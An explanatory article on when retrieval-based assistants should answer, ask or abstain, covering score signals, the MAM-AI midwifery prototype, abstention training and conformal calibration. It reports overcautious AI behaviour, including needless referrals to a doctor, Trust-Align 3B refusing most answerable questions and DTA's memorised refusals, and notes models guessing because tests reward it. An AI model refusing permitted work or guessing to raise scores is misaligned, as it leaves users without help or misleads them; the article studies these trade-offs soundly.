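Two of the sets with time conditions, on law and the workplace, come closest to the subjects of a staff handbook. On legal questions, the top score had an average AUROC of 0.404, so failed searches tended to have higher top scores than successful ones. Using the gap instead raised the AUROC to 0.511, which is close to chance. On workplace questions, the gap made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.670 compared with 0.662 for the top score. The largest gains were on other sets, such as one of mathematical questions, where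 the AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.770.

Counting one relevant document among 25 as success is also lenient, since many assistants pass on only five passages. Holdcroft and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first five documents. On logical questions, the top score then ranged from 0.536 to 0.598 and the gap from 0.583 to 0.663, so the stricter definition changed the results little.

### From a successful search to a correct answer

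An assistant can give a wrong answer even when the search finds a relevant document, because the model may misinterpret it or need a second document that the search missed. It may also answer correctly from its training when the search fails. Holdcroft and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on the 1,384 questions that require logical reasoning. They gave the first five documents to Qwen3.6-27B, instructed it not to refuse, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers against the relevant documents. Then they calculated how accurate the assistant would have been if it had answered only the questions with the strongest signal.

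| Share of questions answered | Correct, selected by top score | Correct, selected by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 65.8 per cent | 74.1 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 65.6 per cent | 71.0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 64.5 per cent | 68.8 per cent |
| All | 63.5 per cent | 63.5 per cent |

These are averages over the 14 search methods in the paper's detailed results, although its text mentions 11. Selecting by top score barely improved on answering everything. Selecting by the gap did clearly better, but lost many correct answers. At 10 per cent coverage, the assistant answers about 138 questions and gets roughly 102 right and 36 wrong. It declines the other 1,246, although it would have answered about 777 of them correctly. Risk falls from 36.5 to 25.9 per cent, so about one answer in four is still wrong among the questions where the signal was strongest.

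The top score predicted correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.513, and the gap did so with an average of 0.573. Both count as failing on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The gap was worse at predicting correct answers than at predicting whether the search had found a relevant document.

Some individual models gave more extreme results. With the embedding model Qwen2, only 39.1 per cent of answers were correct for the 10 per cent of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 65.8 per cent for all questions. Selecting 10 per cent by gap instead gave 76.8 per cent. A company that used Qwen2 and accepted only answers with high top scores would have kept some of its worst answers. With another model, RaDeR, the top score did better than the gap, at 72.5 against 66.7 per cent. Each figure for a 10 per cent selection rests on 138 questions and could be off by seven or eight points either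 way, so the difference for RaDeR may be due to chance, but the difference for Qwen2 is too large for that.

Holdcroft and colleagues used one model to write the answers and one to judge them, and they leave open whether other models would gain as much. They also note that scores may follow different patterns on company documents than on the public collections they used.

### What the gap would do with a near miss

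A more basic limit is that the questions in *The Magnitude Mirage* have relevant documents in the collection, and the signals predict whether the search found one. The results therefore apply if the Polish rule that the employee in Kraków needs is hidden in the annex on family absence, but they don't show what happens when the company has no Polish rule at all.

The gap could easily mislead there. If the handbook contains a single rule on parental leave, for German contracts, that passage will score well above those on holidays and sick leave. The scores could look like those of question B, and the assistant would answer with sixteen weeks. The opposite error could occur if a company has copied its Polish rule into a slide deck, a list of common questions and three wiki pages. The search would then return a flat list of high scores, like that of question A, although every passage on it contains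 the answer. Since company documents are so alike, flat lists may be common.

A company can test both signals on its own records before relying on either. It can record them for its test questions, with the rules deleted and with them in place, and calculate the AUROC. If the near misses score as high as the answerable questions, the threshold is still useful for questions on distant subjects, which it detects well, but the other questions need a check that reads the passages. A language model can do this, much as Gemini did in Google's test for sufficient context, and detect that the contract in the passage is German. This adds an extra model call and a delay, which Holdcroft and colleagues wanted to avoid.

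Weak scores become more useful when a company looks at many questions together. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the scores of 50 new questions differed by more than chance from those of 50 questions that the textbooks could answer. When 30 per cent of the new questions were about general knowledge, the test detected the change in all 500 trials. For medical examination questions from another source, the share had to be at least 60 per cent. A personnel department that ran such a comparison each month would soon notice if employees began to ask about a subject the handbook doesn't cover. It would take much longer to notice questions from a new office in Kraków if they were about subjects the handbook already covers for other offices.

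## An assistant for midwives whose designers tested a similarity threshold

The designers of MAM-AI, an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, tested on their own records whether similarity scores can be used to detect questions the records do not cover. Mistakes in either direction are serious in a clinic, because a nurse who follows a wrong dose can harm a patient, and one who is only told to consult a doctor may have no doctor nearby.

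### An offline prototype

Nurses provide the midwifery care in Zanzibar's public health facilities and lack access to evidence-based information, according to *MAM*AI*, a page from the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, a partner in the project. Internet connections there are unreliable, so MAM-AI runs entirely on an Android device. Its records are 87 documents, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and the health ministries of Tanzania and Zanzibar. The designers split these into 63,650 passages. An embedding model finds the three passages most similar to the nurse's question. Gemma 4 E4B, a language model small enough for a phone, then writes an answer with citations. This took about 43 seconds on the designers' test tablet with the default settings. With more than about five passages, it would have taken longer than a minute, the designers' limit.

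Nurse-midwives have not yet tried the prototype because late funding prevented the planned study. All the results below therefore come from test questions, and language models did the marking. The prototype also works only in English, although Zanzibar is Swahili-speaking.

*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) describes two sets of these questions. A language model wrote the 3,185 questions in the first set, each from a single passage of the guidelines, so the records always contain an answer. Nurses in Kenya wrote the second set, which has 312 primary care cases. These cases had no connection with the guidelines, which may not cover them.

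A language model also graded the retrieved passages from 0 to 6. A passage on the wrong subject gets 0. Any other passage gets up to two points each for its clinical content, how specific its guidance is, and how much of it helps with the question. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote giving the exact substitute tablet scored 6, a passage on encouraging women to take their tablets scored 2, and one on the cost of the tablets scored 0. A passage counts as useful if it scores at least 3, and as complete and specific if it scores at least 5. In a check of 62 passages, a stronger model agreed with the grader on whether a passage was useful in 59 cases, and on whether it was complete and specific in 53. Ren notes that no midwife has reviewed the grades at scale.

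About 78 per cent of the passages the search returned for the first set of questions were useful, compared with 40 per cent for the Kenyan cases. Part of the difference is due to wording, since a question written from a passage tends to resemble it. An organisation that tests its search only on questions generated from its own documents will probably overestimate how well it works.

### A gate to keep out poor passages

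The passages did not improve the answers on average. For each Kenyan case, the designers measured the share of the reference answer's key facts that appeared in the assistant's reply. With the current prompt, the assistant gave 32.8 per cent of the key facts without passages and 27.9 per cent with three. A better embedding model had raised the share of useful passages from 27 to 40 per cent, but the share of key facts rose by only about one percentage point.

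The designers therefore considered a gate that would withhold the passages if their similarity scores were low, so that the model would answer from what it had learned in training. With the usual threshold, the assistant can instead decline to answer if no passage scores high enough. The gate is a reasonable idea for midwifery because the model's training covered some medicine, but it would be a bad one for a staff handbook, because a model without the handbook can only guess at the company's rules.

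To test the idea, they compared scores and grades for the 20 nearest passages to each Kenyan case, 6,228 passages in all. The cosine separated useful passages from the rest with an AUROC of 0.72. The margin between the best passage and the others in the bundle did so with an AUROC of only 0.57. The designers had wanted about 0.80, which they describe as a common rule of thumb. An AUROC of 0.72 still counts as fair on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, so the figure alone doesn't rule out a gate. The results at particular thresholds are more informative:

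| Minimum cosine | Passages kept, in per cent | Share of kept passages that are complete and specific | Share of all complete and specific passages that are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70 | 26.0 per cent | 90.0 per cent |
| 0.55 | 36 | 34.5 per cent | 62.7 per cent |
| 0.60 | 11 | 41.3 per cent | 23.5 per cent |

Without a threshold, about 200 in every 1,000 passages are complete and specific. The strictest threshold keeps 110 of the 1,000, and fewer than half of those, about 45, are complete and specific. It also discards about 150 passages that are complete and specific.

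The gate would also need to predict whether the passages improve the answer. The designers tested this on 300 questions with a different model of similar size, Gemma 3n. The similarity score was no better than chance at separating the questions where passages helped from those where they hurt (AUROC 0.50). A perfect gate would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7 to 35.4 per cent.

The designers did not repeat this test with Gemma 4 and the current prompt, but there is a general reason to expect a poor result. The score compares only the question and the passage, while whether a passage helps depends partly on what the model can already answer without it. If the model can already name the right treatment, even a perfect passage adds little.

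### Why the margin did worse than the score gap

Holdcroft and colleagues found that the score gap predicted a successful search better than the top score did. This seems to conflict with the MAM-AI result for the margin, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Holdcroft and colleagues predicted whether a search had found at least one relevant document, while the MAM-AI figure measures how well the margin separates useful passages from useless ones. The margin describes the whole list of passages. When many of them are useful, their scores may be close together, so a small margin can be a good sign for the individual passages.

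The lists also differed in length. The gap is the difference in score between the first document and the 25th, but MAM-AI's bundle holds only three passages. If the guidelines contain four good passages on a condition, the top three may all score high, leaving almost no gap even though the search worked perfectly. A list of 25 would also include weaker passages, so the gap would remain.

The detailed results from Holdcroft and colleagues give this explanation some support. When they used only the first five documents, the gap's average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.72 on ordinary matching by meaning, and from 0.573 to 0.555 for predicting correct answers to questions that require reasoning. These drops are too small to account for the whole difference, and the studies also used different embedding models and questions. The difference most likely comes from both the short list and the different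 outcome being predicted. Calculating the 25-passage gap for the Kenyan cases and using it to predict whether the search found anything useful would test this directly. For now, the MAM-AI result is evidence against a margin over three passages but provides little evidence about the longer gap.

### The cost of sending nurses to a doctor

A prompt, like a gate, can make an assistant more cautious. With the designers' first prompt, MAM-AI replied to 102 of the 312 Kenyan cases (32.7 per cent) by sending the nurse to a doctor without telling her what to do first. Missing guidelines cannot explain most of these replies, because the records held a useful passage for nearly all the cases.

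The designers then rewrote the prompt to tell the model that the user is a trained clinician and not a patient, that mentioning a country never puts a question out of scope, and that the first steps of treatment come before any referral. The new prompt also allows the model to name standard drugs and doses, with a reminder to check them against the local protocol. If the passages are irrelevant, the model should say so and answer from established medical knowledge.

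| Model and prompt | Key facts given, in per cent | Sent to a doctor without first steps, in per cent | Potentially harmful, in per cent | Dangerous, of 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, first prompt | 13.9 | 32.7 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, new prompt | 27.9 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 1 |
| Gemma 3n, new prompt | 35.1 | 0.6 | 31.4 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, new prompt | 42.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0 |

For Gemma 4, the new prompt removed about 92 needless referrals and added about nine potentially harmful answers. If the judge never counted a bare referral as harmful, the risk among answers that were not bare referrals fell from about 19 to 16 per cent, and the overall harm rate rose because the assistant answered more questions. Whether the new prompt is better overall depends on what nurses do after a bare referral, which only a field study can show.

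The judge marked one answer from Gemma 4 and eleven from Gemma 3n as dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 re-examined them and classified the Gemma 4 answer as standard first aid for a choking child, so that mark was probably a false alarm. It classified about ten of the Gemma 3n answers as real errors. In tests with different prompts, Gemma 3n recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis, and an antibiotic that is unsafe for newborns with jaundice. The designers therefore chose Gemma 4, although it gave fewer of the key facts. No clinician has confirmed these judgments.

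A second test produced a similar result. The designers gave the models suitable passages for 2,989 questions, so search failures could not cause errors. With the new prompt, 3.3 per cent of Gemma 4's answers contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims, compared with 6.5 per cent of Gemma 3n's. The new prompt had a drawback in this test too, as the number of Gemma 4's answers whose main fault was unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

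These rates may be too low because they include only answers that an automatic detector had flagged. When the designers had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers and extrapolated from the results, the estimate for Gemma 4 rose to 23 per cent. They distrust that figure because the method penalises long answers for sound information that the three passages do not contain. It also gave Qwen a rate of 96 per cent in the setting where the first method had found the fewest errors. The comparison between the two Gemma models is therefore more reliable than either model's exact rate.

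### What nurses read when the right passage is missing

For 3.5 per cent of the Kenyan cases (about 11), none of the seven search methods returned a useful passage in its first 20 results. For 10.6 per cent (about 33), none returned a passage that was both complete and specific. The guidelines themselves probably have gaps here, which a better search could not fill.

The designers report that Gemma 4's answers become vague when it lacks a suitable passage. Their main example is a pair of questions about the same pregnant woman, which doesn't show how common the problem is. One question described her as having severe nausea. The search found a section on treatment, and the answer named three suitable antiemetics (drugs that control vomiting) and listed the tests she needed. The other question used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. The search returned a more general section on treatment,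 a definition, and an exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. The answer stated only that "an antiemetic will be given", without naming one.

The records contained the detailed section in both cases and the search failed to find it, but a nurse would read much the same answer if the section did not exist, and she would get no warning. The instruction to point out irrelevant passages did not help, because the general section was about the right condition and lacked only the names of the drugs. A better reply would have told her that the passages found did not name a drug, and she could then have searched again in other words.

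The citations could also have misled her. The designers keep retrieval partly because a nurse can check a cited passage, even though the passages don't improve the average answer. But the second answer cited the student exercise for its information about a steroid for women who lose more than 5 per cent of their weight. That information came from the general section.

Removing such exercises from the records would be a simple improvement. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes another offline assistant for maternal health, whose designers screened its passages more strictly. They took questions and answers from earlier chatbot conversations, checked them against clinical sources, and admitted 21,673 passages that passed clinical validation.

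Even well-chosen sources can disagree. MAM-AI's designers found 16 pairs of passages with conflicting advice. For example, one World Health Organization document puts the start of the active phase of labour at 4 centimetres of cervical dilation, and another puts it at 5. Both passages are relevant to a question about when this phase begins, so a similarity threshold would not resolve the conflict.

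The designers have not yet found a reliable way for MAM-AI to recognise when it should abstain. They expect a usable signal would have to come from the language model, such as its confidence or how consistently it answers the same question. They also want clinicians to decide which cases a nurse-midwife may handle and which she must refer, because a program that detects a likely error still needs a rule for what to tell her.

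## Training a model to decline, and choosing when it should

Language models hold some information about how likely their answers are to be right, and MAM-AI's designers hope to use this kind of signal. But developers mostly train and test models in ways that reward an answer over "I don't know".

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

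"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' plausible but false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can pick up, but birthdays don't, so it can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear just once, the analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. A company's leave allowance is about as arbitrary as a birthday, and most such rules probably never appeared in the training text.

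In the second stage, developers refine the model and could teach it to write "I don't know". But most of the tests they use to judge progress give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions. If one declines the remaining 30, it scores 70. If the other guesses at them and gets 6 right, it scores 76, although it has also given 24 false answers.

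Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think adding a few tests for invented answers would achieve little while so many others penalise abstention. Co-author Santosh Vempala notes in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the argument is entirely theoretical. It does fit a result from Meta's AbstentionBench, in which one series of models got worse at abstaining after developers rewarded answers that a program could check. The argument explains less about near misses, because a passage on German contracts can make a wrong answer look well supported.

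### When an answer is worth the risk

Vempala proposes to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and a negative score for a wrong answer. The same scores determine when an assistant should answer. Let p be the chance that its answer is right, and let L be the cost of a wrong answer, measured against the value of a right one. On average, answering earns:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

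Declining earns 0, so answering is better when this amount is above 0. Rearranged, the condition is:

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, L is 3, and the assistant should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. If L is 9, the chance must be above 90 per cent. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 when L is 3 and 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 when L is 9. Most tests set L to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so its threshold is 50 per cent.

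The ten invented questions used earlier to explain coverage and risk show how L affects the choice of threshold. If the assistant answers all ten, it gets six right and four wrong. At a threshold of 0.70 it gets five right and one wrong, and at 0.85 it gets three right and none wrong. With L at 1, the three settings score 2, 4 and 3 points, so 0.70 is best. With L at 3, they score −6, 2 and 3, so 0.85 is best.

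Declining can be worth more or less than 0. If its value is V, the condition for answering becomes p > (L + V) / (1 + L). When the personnel department can answer the employee in Kraków the same afternoon, a referral has some value, say 0.4. With L at 3, the threshold then rises from 75 to 85 per cent. If a nurse in Zanzibar has no doctor nearby, declining may harm her patient. With V at −1 and L at 9, the threshold falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

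The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose an assistant's estimate is 80 per cent but its answers are right 70 per cent of the time. With L at 3, each answer appears to earn 0.2 points on average but actually loses 0.2. A similarity score can't directly replace p, because a cosine of 0.85 does not mean that the answer has an 85 per cent chance of being right.

### Training on pairs of replies

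Developers can also train a model to decline when it should. Shin and colleagues do this with ERA, sorting questions into the four groups in the table below. To find out what the model can answer without documents, they ask it each question several times and count the right answers. GPT-4o then judges whether the passages contain or imply the answer. They give each question a preferred reply and one or more replies to avoid.

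| Model can answer without documents | Passages contain the answer | Preferred reply | Replies to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | Wrong answers drawn from the passages, and "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The right answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages, and "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, including the right one |

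Three of the four rows list "I don't know" as a reply to avoid. Without those examples, the model could learn that declining is always safe.

The training technique, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were before training. ERA gives extra weight to examples where the model's memory and the passages disagree. Two small added components each divide their belief between "supported", "unsupported" and "undecided". One works from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. The conflict between them is:

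κ = (supported by memory × unsupported by passages) + (unsupported by memory × supported by passages)

If the component without passages assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.2 to "unsupported", and the one with passages assigns 0.1 and 0.8, leaving 0.1 undecided, then κ is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The example's weight is 1 + γ × κ × (1 − undecided share for the passages), where the developer chooses γ. With γ at 1, the weight is about 1.5. If the component that reads the passages is mostly undecided, the weight stays close to 1, so the model learns less from unclear evidence.

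Shin and colleagues compared ERA with DTA, an earlier method that uses the same four groups, on three sets of general-knowledge questions with passages from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1 8B, their published rates imply the following results per 100 questions. The model trained with DTA gave about 35 right answers and 29 wrong ones, and the model trained with ERA gave about 38 right and 18 wrong. That is a clear improvement, but the decision rule shows how far it falls short for serious questions. With L at 3, ERA's score is 38 − 54 = −16, which is worse than declining every question. (The scoring program matched words, so it may have marked some right answers as wrong.)

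Training can also lead a model to memorise when to decline instead of learning to judge whether it can answer. The DTA model declined far too often on questions about events listed in Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025, and Shin and colleagues believe it had memorised patterns of refusal from its training data. ERA scored about twice as high as DTA on a combined measure of the accuracy and completeness of its answers.

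A company could make similar pairs from its own handbook. After deleting the British rule, it would mark "I don't know" as the preferred reply to a question about British leave and "sixteen weeks" as the rejected one. After restoring the rule, it would mark "twelve weeks" as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected. It would need to keep some rules out of training altogether and use them to test whether the model had learned more than the training examples.

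### More abstention, fewer answers

Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain, using the Minecraft questions in DeclineCraft. Trust-Align 3B, based on Qwen2.5-3B, showed the clearest improvement. After one search, it correctly abstained on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent before this training, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones.

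Trust-Align 3B therefore declined about 395 of the 700 answerable questions. The search seldom missed the right passage, so missing passages can explain only a small part of these refusals. At these rates, if only 100 of every 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the training would add about 54 correct refusals, and the trained model would decline about 508 answerable questions.

After training, all three models abstained more and attempted fewer answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved them along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering, without improving on what other models achieve. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general model, abstained correctly slightly less often than Trust-Align 3B (83 per cent) but attempted about 96 per cent of the answerable questions. For an organisation that can choose its model, a better general model may therefore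 be more useful than a small one trained to decline.

### Confidence inside the model

Training sets a single balance between answering and declining, but L differs between a question about the canteen and one about parental leave. An adjustable threshold needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, and there is good evidence that models already contain something like this.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports experiments on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models. The researchers asked each model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions without documents and recorded the probability it gave its chosen answer, adjusted using a separate set of questions to better match its actual accuracy. They then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. The models declined more often when their first-round confidence was low,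 and the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations.

The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They compared its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, on questions it had answered with high and with low confidence. Adding the difference to its activations on new questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer.

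An assistant could also prompt the model to state its confidence. In these experiments, the stated confidence was less reliable than the probabilities as a guide to whether an answer was right, and the internal activations held more information than either. Models also differ in how readily they decline when their confidence is low. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4 per cent of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

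### SABER's two estimates

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SABER, a system that adds two small networks to an unchanged language model. The networks read the model's internal activations to estimate separately whether its own answer is right and whether the answer based on the retrieved text is right.

SABER first records the model's activations for the question alone. The model then writes three chains of reasoning from its own knowledge and three from the retrieved text, each time told to assume that the source it is using is correct. It rereads each chain with a prompt that asks whether the reasoning is factually reliable. SABER discards the yes-or-no answer and records the activations over the reasoning. It averages the three sets of activations for each source and combines the averages with the activations for the question. One network uses the result to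 estimate the chance that the answer from memory is right, and the other does the same for the answer from the text.

To train the networks, Zhu and colleagues collected about 69,000 questions, each with a passage. Many of the passages had been altered to support a false answer. They had each language model answer every question with and without its passage, and checked both answers against the known one. The networks learned to predict the results from the activations. The researchers set aside a tenth of the questions for testing.

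If both estimates are below the threshold, SABER replies "I don't know". Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher estimate. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last four columns are calculated from the published coverage and risk.

| Threshold | Coverage, in per cent | Risk, in per cent | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Points if L = 3 | Points if L = 9 |
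|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 22.8 | −7 | −144 |
| 0.30 | 74.3 | 21.0 | 58.7 | 15.6 | 12 | −82 |
| 0.50 | 65.1 | 16.3 | 54.5 | 10.6 | 23 | −41 |
| 0.70 | 57.0 | 12.7 | 49.8 | 7.2 | 28 | −15 |
| 0.85 | 50.2 | 10.0 | 45.2 | 5.0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 41.2 | 7.8 | 38.0 | 3.2 | 28 | 9 |

Per 100 questions, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 removes about 7 wrong answers and only 2 to 3 right ones. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.95 removes 4 wrong answers and almost 12 right ones, which is worthwhile if L is 9 but makes almost no difference if L is 3.

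The scores peak at thresholds of 0.85 for L = 3 and 0.95 for L = 9, higher than the 0.75 and 0.90 that would be best if SABER's estimates were accurate probabilities. The published figures also imply that answers with an estimate between 0.90 and 0.95 were right only about four times in five. Estimates in the upper range are therefore too high, and a company should choose its threshold by counting right and wrong answers on its own questions.

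SABER did much better than instructions alone. The best of the prompts tested on Llama told the model to judge whether the document was reliable, use its own knowledge as well, and write "I don't know" if neither was enough. With that prompt, the model answered 59.8 per cent of the questions and got 28.8 per cent of those answers wrong. SABER answered almost as many, 58.9 per cent, and got 13.6 per cent of them wrong. However, SABER had an advantage over the prompt because it had trained on questions from the same collections.

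Zhu and colleagues tested how well the model handles unfamiliar collections by leaving one collection at a time out of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on five of the seven collections fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. On ConflictBank, whose passages follow an unusual format, it fell from 79.7 to 54.3 per cent. These tests did not include abstention, so they don't show how many more wrong answers would pass a given threshold on an unfamiliar collection.

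A staff handbook would also be unfamiliar. SABER's training passages often support a false answer, while the German leave rule is true but doesn't apply to the person asking. A company could add such near misses to the training, but it would need many questions with known answers. It would also need a model whose activations it can read, which rules out most commercial services. Writing six chains of reasoning for every question would slow the assistant down. The tests covered only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

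### Conformal abstention

SABER lets a company choose its threshold but gives no guarantee about the resulting errors. Conformal abstention chooses the threshold so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a set limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, from 2024, introduced the method for questions answered without documents. The method scores confidence by asking the model the same question several times and having it judge how similar its answers are.

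The company first collects calibration questions with known answers and records the assistant's score and whether its answer is right. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers that the assistant would still give. It then picks the lowest threshold at which:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration questions, k is the number of wrong answers that pass the threshold, and α is the highest acceptable rate. The 1 added to k allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. With 199 questions and a limit of 5 per cent, k + 1 can be at most 10, so at most nine wrong answers can pass. With fewer than 19 questions, a threshold would miss this limit even if no wrong answers passed it.

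This method guarantees that the next question has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer, on average over the calibration sets and questions that might have come up. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the confidence score works or whether the score is a true probability. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), the method kept errors within the limit on several sets of questions. On a set with long answers, it also declined much less often than methods based on word probabilities.

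The 5 per cent limit is a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. If the assistant answers only 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, it meets the limit even though 25 per cent of its answers are wrong. An employee who receives an answer will care more about the 25 per cent. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes another method, COIN, which with high probability limits the error rate among the answers given.

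A guarantee also can't make a poor signal useful. If the model reads the German passage on every attempt, it may always answer "sixteen weeks", and its consistency will look like confidence. When many calibration questions are like this, the procedure has to set a very high threshold, and the assistant stays within the limit by declining most questions, including those it would have answered correctly.

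### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pile. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), this can fail if the calibration questions are hand-picked, the developer later updates the system, or someone chooses new questions to defeat it. Similarly, if a company calibrates its assistant on enquiries from Germany and Britain and then opens an office in Kraków, the 5 per cent limit is no longer guaranteed for the questions it receives.

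A conformal rule can miss its target error rate by a wide margin when it is calibrated on one kind of data and used on another. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) uses such a rule to decide how much of a model's step-by-step reasoning to accept as free of errors. When the rule was calibrated on arithmetic and used on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the error rate was 14.8 per cent against a target of 5 per cent. When it was calibrated on GSM8K and used on arithmetic, the rate was close to the target, though this was not guaranteed. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) likewise found that conformal filters for false claims were not robust when the calibration claims came from a different source than the new ones.

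*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) has the most relevant result for near misses. It tests a program that flags citations that don't support a claim. The program caught the promised share of bad citations when they resembled those used for calibration. Whether the guarantee held on other material depended on how difficult the bad citations in the calibration set were. Recalibrating on bad citations from the new material restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations, including good ones flagged by mistake.

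A company that calibrates with questions about football and the weather could make the same mistake. An assistant can decline those easily, so a low threshold would appear safe, but the assistant would then answer near misses that it should decline. The unanswerable questions in the calibration set should be as common and as difficult as those in the real enquiries. In practice, this means taking a random sample of real enquiries and having the personnel department check the answers.

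If the mix of questions changes only moderately, the company can give more weight to calibration questions of the kinds that have become more common. That doesn't help with the first questions from Kraków, because the calibration set contains no Polish questions to reweight. It is safer to send these questions to a person until the personnel department has checked enough of them to recalibrate.

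## Asking the user or a colleague for the missing information

An assistant that is missing a fact has to ask the person who has it. An employee in Kraków who asks how much leave she gets, for example, knows when she joined the company. But if nobody has written down how many weeks the company grants on Polish contracts, only the personnel department can settle that. Asking her for the rule wastes her time, and if the assistant forwards her question without her start date, an officer has to write back and ask for it.

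People can also be wrong about their own situation. An employee on secondment from Berlin may believe she has a Polish contract when her German one still applies. A reply that relies on what she wrote should repeat it ("since you have a Polish contract and joined in 2023") so she can notice the mistake.

### How PassiveQA chooses between answering, asking and abstaining

*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks about redundancy pay. The assistant finds the right clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. It never finds out that this employee has worked there for only fourteen months. The clause is correct and the reply matches it, so checking the reply against its source would not reveal the error.

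PassiveQA tries to prevent this by listing the facts that a question requires. It separates those already known from the question and the documents from those still missing, and calculates how incomplete the information is:

I = missing facts / (known facts + missing facts)

If the system knows the type of leave and the contract but not the start date, I, the fraction of needed facts that are missing, is 1/3. This fraction isn't enough to decide what to do, because it would also be 1/3 if the missing fact were the company's rule. The system therefore has to judge whether the user could supply what is missing. It answers if nothing is missing, asks the user if she can supply the missing fact, and otherwise abstains. It cannot ask a colleague.

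Baidya describes this as choosing the action with the highest expected value but assigns no numbers. The scoring rule for wrong answers can provide them. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −3 because it does three times as much harm as a right one does good. If the assistant has a 60 per cent chance of being right without the start date, answering at once scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than declining. If the start date raises the chance to 95 per cent, answering with it scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. Even if asking lowers the score by 0.1 for the user's time and patience, and half the users never reply, it still scores 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3.

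Instead of asking, the assistant can give each figure with its condition. This works well when a single condition separates two figures, but three yes-or-no conditions can produce eight cases, and few employees would want to read them all to find their own.

### Rules and prompts that seldom led to a question

Before training a model to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, Baidya tested three ways of building an assistant around Mistral 7B, a small language model, on 900 questions. The correct response was to answer a third of the questions, ask for missing information on another third, and abstain on the rest.

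| In per cent | Basic search | Improved search | Fixed rules before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct action | 34.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Asked when it should have asked | 2.0 | 12.0 | 40.0 |
| Abstained when it should have abstained | 26.0 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| Hallucination rate | 42.7 | 51.7 | 33.8 |

The first two versions chose correctly barely more often than a program that answered every question, which would have chosen correctly 33 per cent of the time. The improved search combined keywords with embeddings, reordered the results and had the model check its own decision. It found more material that looked relevant, and the hallucination rate rose. The details are uncertain because the paper's text gives different figures for the basic version (12 per cent for asking and 9 for abstaining) from those in its table.

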